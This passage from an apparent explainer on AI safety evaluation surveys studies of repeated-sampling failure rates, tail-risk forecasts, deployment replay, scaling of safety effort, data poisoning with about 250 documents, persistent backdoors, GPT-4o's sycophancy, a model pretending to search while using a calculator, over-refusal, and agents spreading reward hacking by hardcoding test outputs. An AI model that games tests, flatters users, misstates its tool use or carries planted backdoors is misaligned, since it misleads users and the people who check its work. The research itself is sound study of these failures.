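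That mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's lower figure, but it doesn't show whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Average human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of none would be only weak evidence that the cars were safer. At least one crash involving a Waymo car has also been fatal. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo's car was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers. Counting this death raises the upper bound on Waymo's death rate to about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human average.

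The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures. Waymo found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference over 270 million miles. The exact percentage depends on what counts as a comparable driver, which Waymo decided.

Those miles also come from a changing system, since Waymo updates its software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that one of the two recalls still had no fix by 30 November. A good fix should make the cars safer, but miles driven before the fix are weaker evidence about how safe the cars are after it.

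On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets. The company says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so these events would not have changed its injury figures.

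Millions of ordinary miles are weak evidence of how a car handles a closed freeway, just as they were weak evidence of how a whole fleet would handle a city full of dark traffic lights. The relevant number of trials is the number of closures the cars have met. If they met one closure in every 100,000 freeway miles (an invented figure), ten million freeway miles would include only 100 closures. Even if the cars handled all 100 without a failure, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be 3 percent per closure.

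Even 100 encounters might count as fewer than 100 trials, because the 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. Cars that run the same software and meet the same cones in the same place will probably make the same decision, so ten cars passing one closure safely is closer to one successful trial than to ten.

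## Do AI safety results hold from thousands of queries to billions?

A language model can refuse a harmful request and then comply with the same request a minute later, so a test that takes only one answer to each question misses part of the risk.

### One answer per question

Suppose a test asks two models the same 1,000 harmful questions once each, and each model gives about ten harmful answers. The first model always answers the same ten questions and always refuses the rest. The second has a 1 percent chance of giving a harmful answer each time it is asked any of the questions. The models get about the same score, and they are equally risky if people ask each question only once. But someone who asks every question 100 times will get at least one harmful answer to about 63 percent of them from the second model, and still only 1 percent from the first.

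Real models behave more like the second one than test scores suggest. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful questions to five fairly small models. They first took one answer, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
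|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Few people would ask 10,000 times, but a popular chatbot may get much the same request from thousands of people.

Another model judged the answers, and with 10,000 tries it had 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each question. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model look unsafe on 63 percent of the questions. Olmo's result suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, because even if all of Olmo's flagged answers were mistakes, the judge would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. If it is as accurate with the other models, its mistakes can't explain most of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

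### What counts as a failure

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates the number of incidents from repeated answers to the same prompts. The study collected 100 answers to each of 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, or 9,000 answers per model, with the models set to be as predictable as possible. It multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents.

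The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The table gives expected incidents per 100,000 queries for two of the models.

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers, or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Harmful answers, no clear refusal, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma often hedged when it should have refused, while GPT-OSS more often produced nonsense. GPT-OSS does better on every definition, but it could be eleven times as safe as Gemma or only two and a half times, depending on the definition.

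Broadwater presents the multiplication as an approximation that assumes independent answers, but the expected number is correct even if failures cluster. Clustering does make the actual number in a given week much less predictable. A bigger problem is that the estimate holds only if the 100,000 queries resemble the test prompts, which were chosen for their risk. If only one query in 1,000 is of that kind, 100,000 queries would lead to about five harmful answers from Gemma, not 5,361.

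With only three answers per prompt, the two models had scored almost the same, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS, and Broadwater concludes that shallow testing had hidden the difference. This doesn't quite follow, because taking more answers makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically lower it. Under the study's scoring rules, the repeated answers would score about 0.88 and 0.92, and chance is unlikely to explain drops that large on the same prompts. Something else probably differed between the two tests, so they are weak evidence about how many answers a test needs.

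### Forecasting from near misses

Repeating each question helps with the questions in the test, but users of a deployed system will also ask questions that no tester asked. Jones and colleagues use near misses to try to forecast how bad the worst of these will be, much as an engineer might estimate the risk of a flood from how close a river came to the top of a levee in ordinary years.

The *elicitation probability* of a query, p, is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of one in a thousand is a near miss and one with a p of one in a billion is not, but both may have produced nothing but refusals in a hundred answers.

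Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The riskiest of n queries will typically have an elicitation probability near Q(n). A test of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), and the problem is to estimate Q(1,000,000) from them.

Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so a line that extends upwards indefinitely never implies a probability above 1. They then take the ten highest scores in the test. The i-th highest of m scores stands for the level that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries would reach. Finally they fit a straight line through the ten points,

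log(fraction of queries that reach ψ) = aψ + b

and extend it to the fraction 1/n. The score there converts back to a probability through p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. The highest of many random values tends to follow one of three patterns, whatever the values are. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the fraction falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that language models should follow this pattern, so the case for the method depends mostly on how well it predicts.

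Here is an invented example. A test has 999 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 percent, the tenth riskiest has 0.1 percent, and the eight between them happen to lie on the same line. The riskiest query stands for a fraction of 1/1,000 and has a score of −1.53. The tenth stands for 10/1,000, or 1/100, and has a score of −1.93. The line through them is log(fraction) = −5.68ψ − 15.58, which gives

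| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.31 | 26% |

A quick way to check this is to write the probabilities as powers of ten. The first two are 10^(−3) and 10^(−2), so the exponent shrinks by a third, and it shrinks by a third again at each further step, to −1.33, −0.89 and −0.59.

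If the testers had sampled one answer to each of the ten riskiest queries, they would have had only about a 3 percent chance of seeing a failure. By estimating each of those queries' probability of failure instead, they can predict that a million queries will include one that produces a failure in about a quarter of its answers.

### How good the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They used a small random sample of the queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set would be, then compared the forecasts with the actual result.

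When the straight-line method was used to forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, which went down to 100 queries, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe enough to release.

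The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude even though 72 percent of forecasts had an error below 1, so the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. These misses are less alarming than they seem, because most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is tiny even for a successful query. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, and in 75 percent of cases the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

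When failures are rare, estimating their rate by sampling whole answers takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is a thousand times as likely from the altered copy therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly sampling the original model, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

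None of these experiments comes near a billion queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, and note that nobody could afford to check it before release.

### Queries unlike those in the test

The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of query in the same proportions. In the experiments this was true by design, since one model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions.

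Even then, a test can be too small to include every kind of query. Suppose one real query in 10,000 is an unusual kind that the model handles badly. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these, while a billion queries would contain about 100,000. If the sample contains none, the line through its ten highest scores describes only the ordinary queries.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast fails on more natural prompts, which came from real users and had been marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts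 to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60. The method may have done worse here because real users' prompts are more varied than prompts that one model wrote to order.

A better formula won't necessarily help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast based on common queries can work if a model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose changing the model instead, by training it until its worst failures fall where the line predicts. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. But a model trained to score well on a measure of risk may do so without becoming safer, a worry Schwarzer and Niekum share.

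Queries in real use can also differ in kind from those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study this, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users take new models into new settings. Even small differences may make a test misleading. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without changing its meaning. For one question as originally worded, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries, but for the worst rewording the estimate was 28 percent.

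Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for "unseen" queries, but these were a random 70 percent of the rewordings, so nearly every question in the forecast closely resembled others in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a harder forecast, using a game where users try to extract a password from a model. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest of four types of attack, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

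### The GPT-4o update

A small trial can also mislead us about common behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested a new version of its model. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to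 like it.

No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and managers had to decide whether to act on this vague concern despite good metrics. They released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

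A bigger trial would probably not have prevented this. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so ten times as many users would have rated it just as favourably, with a smaller margin of error. The 3/n rule doesn't help if testers count the wrong thing. OpenAI's early assessment was that training had contributed in a similar way, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several other changes may also have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, a pattern also seen in the accidents that Perrow studied.

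OpenAI writes that use had also changed, with people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier. Flattery may do far more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone debugging a spreadsheet. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good.

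### Replaying real conversations

When test questions don't resemble what users ask, developers can test a new model on real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model. After release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

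They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For the latest, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They reconstructed the forecasts for the other three after the fact.

Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had provoked bad replies in the past, was right for 7 of the 13, about chance. Replay's predicted rates also correlated closely with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

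That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others in one model after another. A fairer test compares replay with a forecast that rates won't change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It did better where rates had changed by at least half, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody knows in advance which categories will have them.

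The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this would fall from 11 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35. The main cause seems to have been differences between the replay system and the real one, rather than changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They have since fixed one of the differences, but an agent that edits files and calls other services is harder to replay, because the files and services have to be simulated too.

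Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it examined did worse in tests of agent safety than in comparable real situations. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it notices a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Some models may therefore fail a test because they have misunderstood its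 purpose. Underestimating a model's safety is less dangerous than overestimating it, but it could still lead a company to choose the wrong model or to fix a problem that users don't have.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is encouraging for independent testing of chatbots, though the chats are old and come from ChatGPT, so they may suit other companies' models less well.

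By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed replay as one of the company's regular methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. Replay needs to be combined with other methods because it is poor at detecting rare failures. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Even if their search catches everything that appears at least ten times, a sample of that size can rule out only behaviours more common than about one in 35,000. A behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies.

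Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which could reveal rarer failures with the same amount of compute. This would still miss failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked, because nobody had yet asked for tasks that need them.

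## Do AI safety results hold from small models to large ones?

Developers often test safety techniques on small models, which are much cheaper to train than large ones. Size usually means the number of parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many as the smallest. Whether a safety finding transfers across that range depends mainly on the risk, because some failures become rarer as models grow and others become more common.

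Both happen in Gemma-3, a family of Google models that anyone can download. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used 1,768 newly generated harmful requests, many based on documented incidents, and 1,281 factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. Other models judged the replies.

| Parameters | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Wrong answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.2% | 53.6% |
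| 4 billion | 8.6% | 25.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 17.3% |
| 27 billion | 14.5% | 14.4% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the rise in unsafe replies from 6.2 to 14.5 percent, though it could explain the small dip at the end. The larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful answer in full.

Growth doesn't always have this effect. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models gave unsafe replies about 1 percent of the time at every size from 4 to 122 billion parameters. They also refused roughly a fifth of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so part of their safety came from refusing too much.

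The safe rate for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model is 85.5 percent in the main results but 13.5 percent in a comparison of two judges, apparently for the same requests and the same judge. The discrepancy is unexplained. If the lower figure is right, safety fell far more steeply with size than the main results table suggests.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier research, which also has mixed results. In one study, assistants trained on human feedback became harder to provoke into harmful answers as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another study found no relationship between size and resistance to such attacks within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at judging whether their own answers were right, but they also agreed more readily with users' opinions. Most of these comparisons cover only two to five model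 sizes.

### Safety through incapability

A small model can look safe because it isn't able to do the dangerous thing. In one example from Deniz and colleagues, a user asks how to word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators don't remove them. The 27-billion-parameter model explains several ways to evade moderation, while the 1-billion-parameter model offers general advice on phrasing. The judge counted the small model's reply as safe, but the model hadn't refused and may have lacked information about the techniques.

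Robot planning allows a clearer measurement. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write action plans for robots. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. A program checks each plan against fixed rules, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement.

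The researchers gave 1,044 difficult tasks to 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters. For each tenfold increase in size, the share of tasks with a workable plan, meaning one a robot could carry out, rose by 26.8 percentage points on average. The share with a workable plan that was also safe rose by 12.0 points, or 0.45 times as fast (95 percent interval 0.34 to 0.55). The other 14.8 points came from workable but dangerous plans, which therefore also became more common as models grew.

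Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of plans that avoided the danger, whether or not they would have worked. It rose by only 4.5 points per tenfold increase in model size. Multiplying this share by the share of workable plans closely approximates the share that are both workable and safe. The last two columns below use this approximation.

| Model | Workable plans | Plans that avoid the danger | Workable and safe | Workable and dangerous |
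|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, 671 billion | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, size not public | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81% | 18% |

The 3-billion-parameter model is the worst of the four at avoiding danger, but almost none of its plans work, so a test that counted only dangerous workable plans would rank it as by far the safest. To find out whether a larger model is better at avoiding danger, a developer has to count failures only among the tasks the model can do. The total number of dangerous workable plans still matters to anyone near the robot.

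GPT-5 did much better than the open models, as did two of Google's reasoning models. Something in their training, perhaps combined with the extra reasoning, seems to improve safety, which size alone barely does. Zhang and colleagues can't identify it because the companies don't publish their methods. Reasoning alone was not enough, since every open reasoning model in the study avoided danger in fewer than 57 percent of its plans.

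### Size is rarely the only difference

Companies usually train larger models on more data, and often with different methods, so a difference between a small and a large model may have little to do with size.

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts that invite a model to flatter the user or agree with something false or unethical. The 8,830 replies received sycophancy scores from 1 (none) to 5. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic, averaging 1.46 against 1.53. Size can't explain why the order reversed, so Google probably changed something in the training. Pro's larger size is also inferred from the product names, since Google doesn't publish parameter counts.

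The difference of 0.07 between Pro and Flash in generation 3.0 is too small to rely on. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the models tested. DeepSeek V3, a judge from another company, scored most replies about half a point lower than Gemini did, but gave almost the same scores on a separate batch of Flash replies. This inconsistency is several times as large as the difference between Pro and Flash.

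A few sentences instructing the model to put truth before agreement mattered much more than the choice of model. They lowered the average score across all eight versions from 2.21 to 1.16.

The definition of failure can also change which of two models looks safer. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents choose tools with more power than a task requires. GPT-5.4 failed in 66.6 percent of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 59.3 percent. But *FORTIS* also counts it as a failure when a model gives no usable answer, which the larger model did in 22.8 percent of cases. If only overly powerful choices count, the larger model did better, failing in 43.8 percent of cases compared with 58.8 percent for the smaller one.

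The way people deploy a model can also matter a great deal. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered under six conditions. One provided only the question, others added pages from a medical reference site, and another added a short explanation by a clinician.

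The researchers counted high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly cause serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The clinicians' explanations cut these from 12.0 to 2.6 percent on average, compared with 9.6 percent for standard retrieval from the reference site. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so 2.6 percent is a best case, and hospitals could not count on achieving it.

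The deployment condition accounted for 45 percent of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model's family for 8 percent. This is strong evidence that conditions matter. It is weaker evidence that they matter more than size, because a family can contain both small and large models, and the effect of size within a family is part of the variation that neither factor explains. The spread within families is better evidence, and it shrank from 3.8 percentage points to 1.0 when models had the clinician's explanation. Good information can apparently make up for much of what a small model lacks, at least on these questions.

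### The number of poisoned documents

Sometimes a finding transfers from small models to large ones, but only when it is measured in the right unit. Companies train language models largely on text from the internet, so an attacker can publish documents designed to corrupt the models. This is called *data poisoning*, and it can give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase.

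In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough to corrupt models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough to corrupt a small model trained on 10 million documents, or 0.0025 percent of its data. About 250 would still be enough to corrupt a large model trained on 200 million. A company that assumed the percentage transfers would expect an attacker to need 5,000, and so would overestimate the difficulty of the attack by a factor of 20. A filter that keeps poisoned text below a fixed percentage would also let more of it through as the training data grew.

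The main attack in these experiments made models produce gibberish after the trigger, which is easier to teach than subtle sabotage. Models with 13 billion parameters are also much smaller than today's leading ones, so the number may not stay constant at larger sizes. It could even fall, since Canale cites a separate study in which larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, were more susceptible to poisoning than smaller ones.

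### Does safety take more effort as models grow?

A larger model may behave worse before safety training and still be easy to correct. Canale therefore proposes measuring the effort needed to keep each risk below a fixed limit, such as harmful answers to no more than 5 percent of test questions. The proposed formula is

effort = aN^α

where N is the model's size or another measure of its capability. The constant a sets the overall level of effort, and the exponent α sets how fast the effort grows. Effort can mean the computing power or the number of training examples needed to reach the limit. It can also mean the number of failures that a fixed search finds, or the capability that the model loses when developers correct it.

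Canale assumes that a developer's budget grows in proportion to N. Safety then takes up a share of the budget proportional to aN^α ÷ N = aN^(α − 1). If a model becomes ten times as large:

| α | Effort is multiplied by | Share of the budget is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 |

Growth helps if α is below 1 and hurts if α is above 1. Canale calls the second case alignment debt. When α is between 0 and 1, growth helps only in relative terms, because the total effort still rises. The threshold is lower than 1 if the budget grows more slowly than the model.

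Each exponent applies to one risk, one method of correction and one test, so a better method can lower it. The exponents should not be averaged across risks, because the risk with the highest exponent eventually accounts for nearly all the effort.

### Why small models give too low an exponent

Suppose a developer has to correct two kinds of failure in a model with N billion parameters. One kind takes 9N^0.5 units of effort and the other takes N^1.5. The developer measures the total effort at 1 and 10 billion parameters and fits a single power law to the two results.

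| N (billions) | First kind | Second kind | Total | Total ÷ N | Forecast from the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 | (measured) |
| 10 | 28 | 32 | 60 | 6 | (measured) |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 11 | 361 |
| 1,000 | 285 | 31,623 | 31,907 | 32 | 2,169 |

Growth helps between the two small models, and the fit (α = 0.78) suggests that it will keep helping. But at 1,000 billion parameters, the true effort is almost 15 times the forecast, and safety's share of the budget is more than three times what it was at the start.

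Canale proves that such a fit is always too low for larger models if the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents. At any size, the total's exponent is the average of the terms' exponents, weighted by each term's share of the effort. At N = 1, the first kind of failure accounts for 90 percent of the effort, so the exponent is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6. As N grows, the faster-growing term takes a larger share, which raises the exponent to 1 at N = 9 and 1.42 at N = 100. A fit averages the exponents over the sizes the developer measured, so it underestimates the exponent at every larger size.

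The proof requires every term to be positive and to grow or shrink with its own constant exponent. If one kind of failure levels off or disappears in large models, a prediction fitted to small models can be too high instead. Developers who see only some of the failures may also miss the ones that grow fastest.

### The first measured exponents

Canale has estimated exponents for several risks, and registered the main methods and decision rules in advance.

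| Risk | Models | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia, 8 sizes up to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | no estimate | |

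The spam result comes from other researchers' public data. They had trained each classifier against attacks, and Canale calculated how much computing power it took to bring the attackers' success rate down to 10 percent. This fell from about 0.3 percent of the computing power used in the original training for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. But the smallest model went through 60 rounds of training against attacks and the largest through only 5, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. These differences probably inflated the small models' figures and made α too low.

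For the Qwen2.5 models, Canale trained a small add-on to each model and counted the examples needed to reach the limit. Larger models needed far fewer examples to correct false answers, partly because they started closer to the 10 percent limit. Before the correction, the smallest model answered falsely 53 percent of the time and the largest 12 percent. When Canale instead calculated the effort needed to halve each model's error rate, α rose to 0.57, with an upper bound of 1.00. The result for risky preferences held up better, since larger models started at about the same rate as smaller ones.

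The result for sycophancy is undetermined because the interval for α includes 1. As the untrained models grew, they went from agreeing with the user's stated view 61 percent of the time to 96 percent, but the effort needed to correct this did not clearly grow faster than model size. The registered runs, including one at 72 billion parameters that was unusually hard to correct, gave α = 0.89. Two further runs at that size went smoothly and lowered the estimate to 0.83.

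The backdoor was the hardest to correct. Canale planted one in each model and tried to remove it with safety training. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed it at every model size when the examples included the trigger phrase, but when they didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The experiment may exaggerate how persistent backdoors are, because each one was in a separate add-on that the safety training could not change.

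In a repeat of the experiment on another model family, Qwen3, with up to 14 billion parameters, the exponents for false answers and risky preferences were again below 1. The result for risky preferences depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during the correction to count as a success. Without that model, the exponent α was 0.85 and the interval included 1.

The Qwen2.5 results also show the pattern the proof predicts. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, α is 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky preferences, compared with −0.05 and 0.48 over the full range. Curved fits put α at about 1.15 and 0.99 at the largest size, with wide uncertainty. Most of the advantage of growth came at the smaller sizes, and it may have run out by 72 billion parameters.

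Canale makes no claim about today's leading models. The Qwen experiments used one training method per risk and mostly two-choice questions, so the models may have partly learned the test format. The measured effort also covers only training. It leaves out evaluation, which took 45 to 71 percent of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and the work of finding failures. The backdoor results suggest that finding failures could matter most, because the correction took little training once the trigger was known.

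## Do AI safety results hold from one agent to many, and from short tasks to long ones?

Developers mostly test one model at a time, on tasks that take minutes. Companies increasingly run copies of that model in teams, for hours or days. In a team, the same model's input also includes other agents' work, and on a long task it includes hours of the model's own earlier work.

### Cheating that spreads

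Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. This is a form of *reward hacking*, earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

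Vaid fixed the design and main analysis of all 17 experiments in advance. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it played, and about 80 percent of them ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read a shared record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

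Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than to teamwork. Of the single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not read it. Team size also made almost no difference. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

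Adding agents therefore has little effect by itself, but it matters once the agents are connected. Suppose 16 agents each have a 7 percent chance of cheating. If they work separately, about one of them cheats, and doubling the number of agents doubles the number of cheats. If they share a record that marks cheats as accepted, one cheat in the first round leads nearly all the other agents to cheat in the next. The chance of at least one first-round cheat is 69 percent with 16 agents and 99 percent with 64, because each extra agent is another possible source.

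### Why rejecting a cheat was not enough

An accepted cheat may encourage other agents to copy it by suggesting that the rule isn't enforced. It also gives them working code for a test that honest code can't pass. Vaid found evidence for both effects. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, but most agents still copied the cheat.

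In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents still saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

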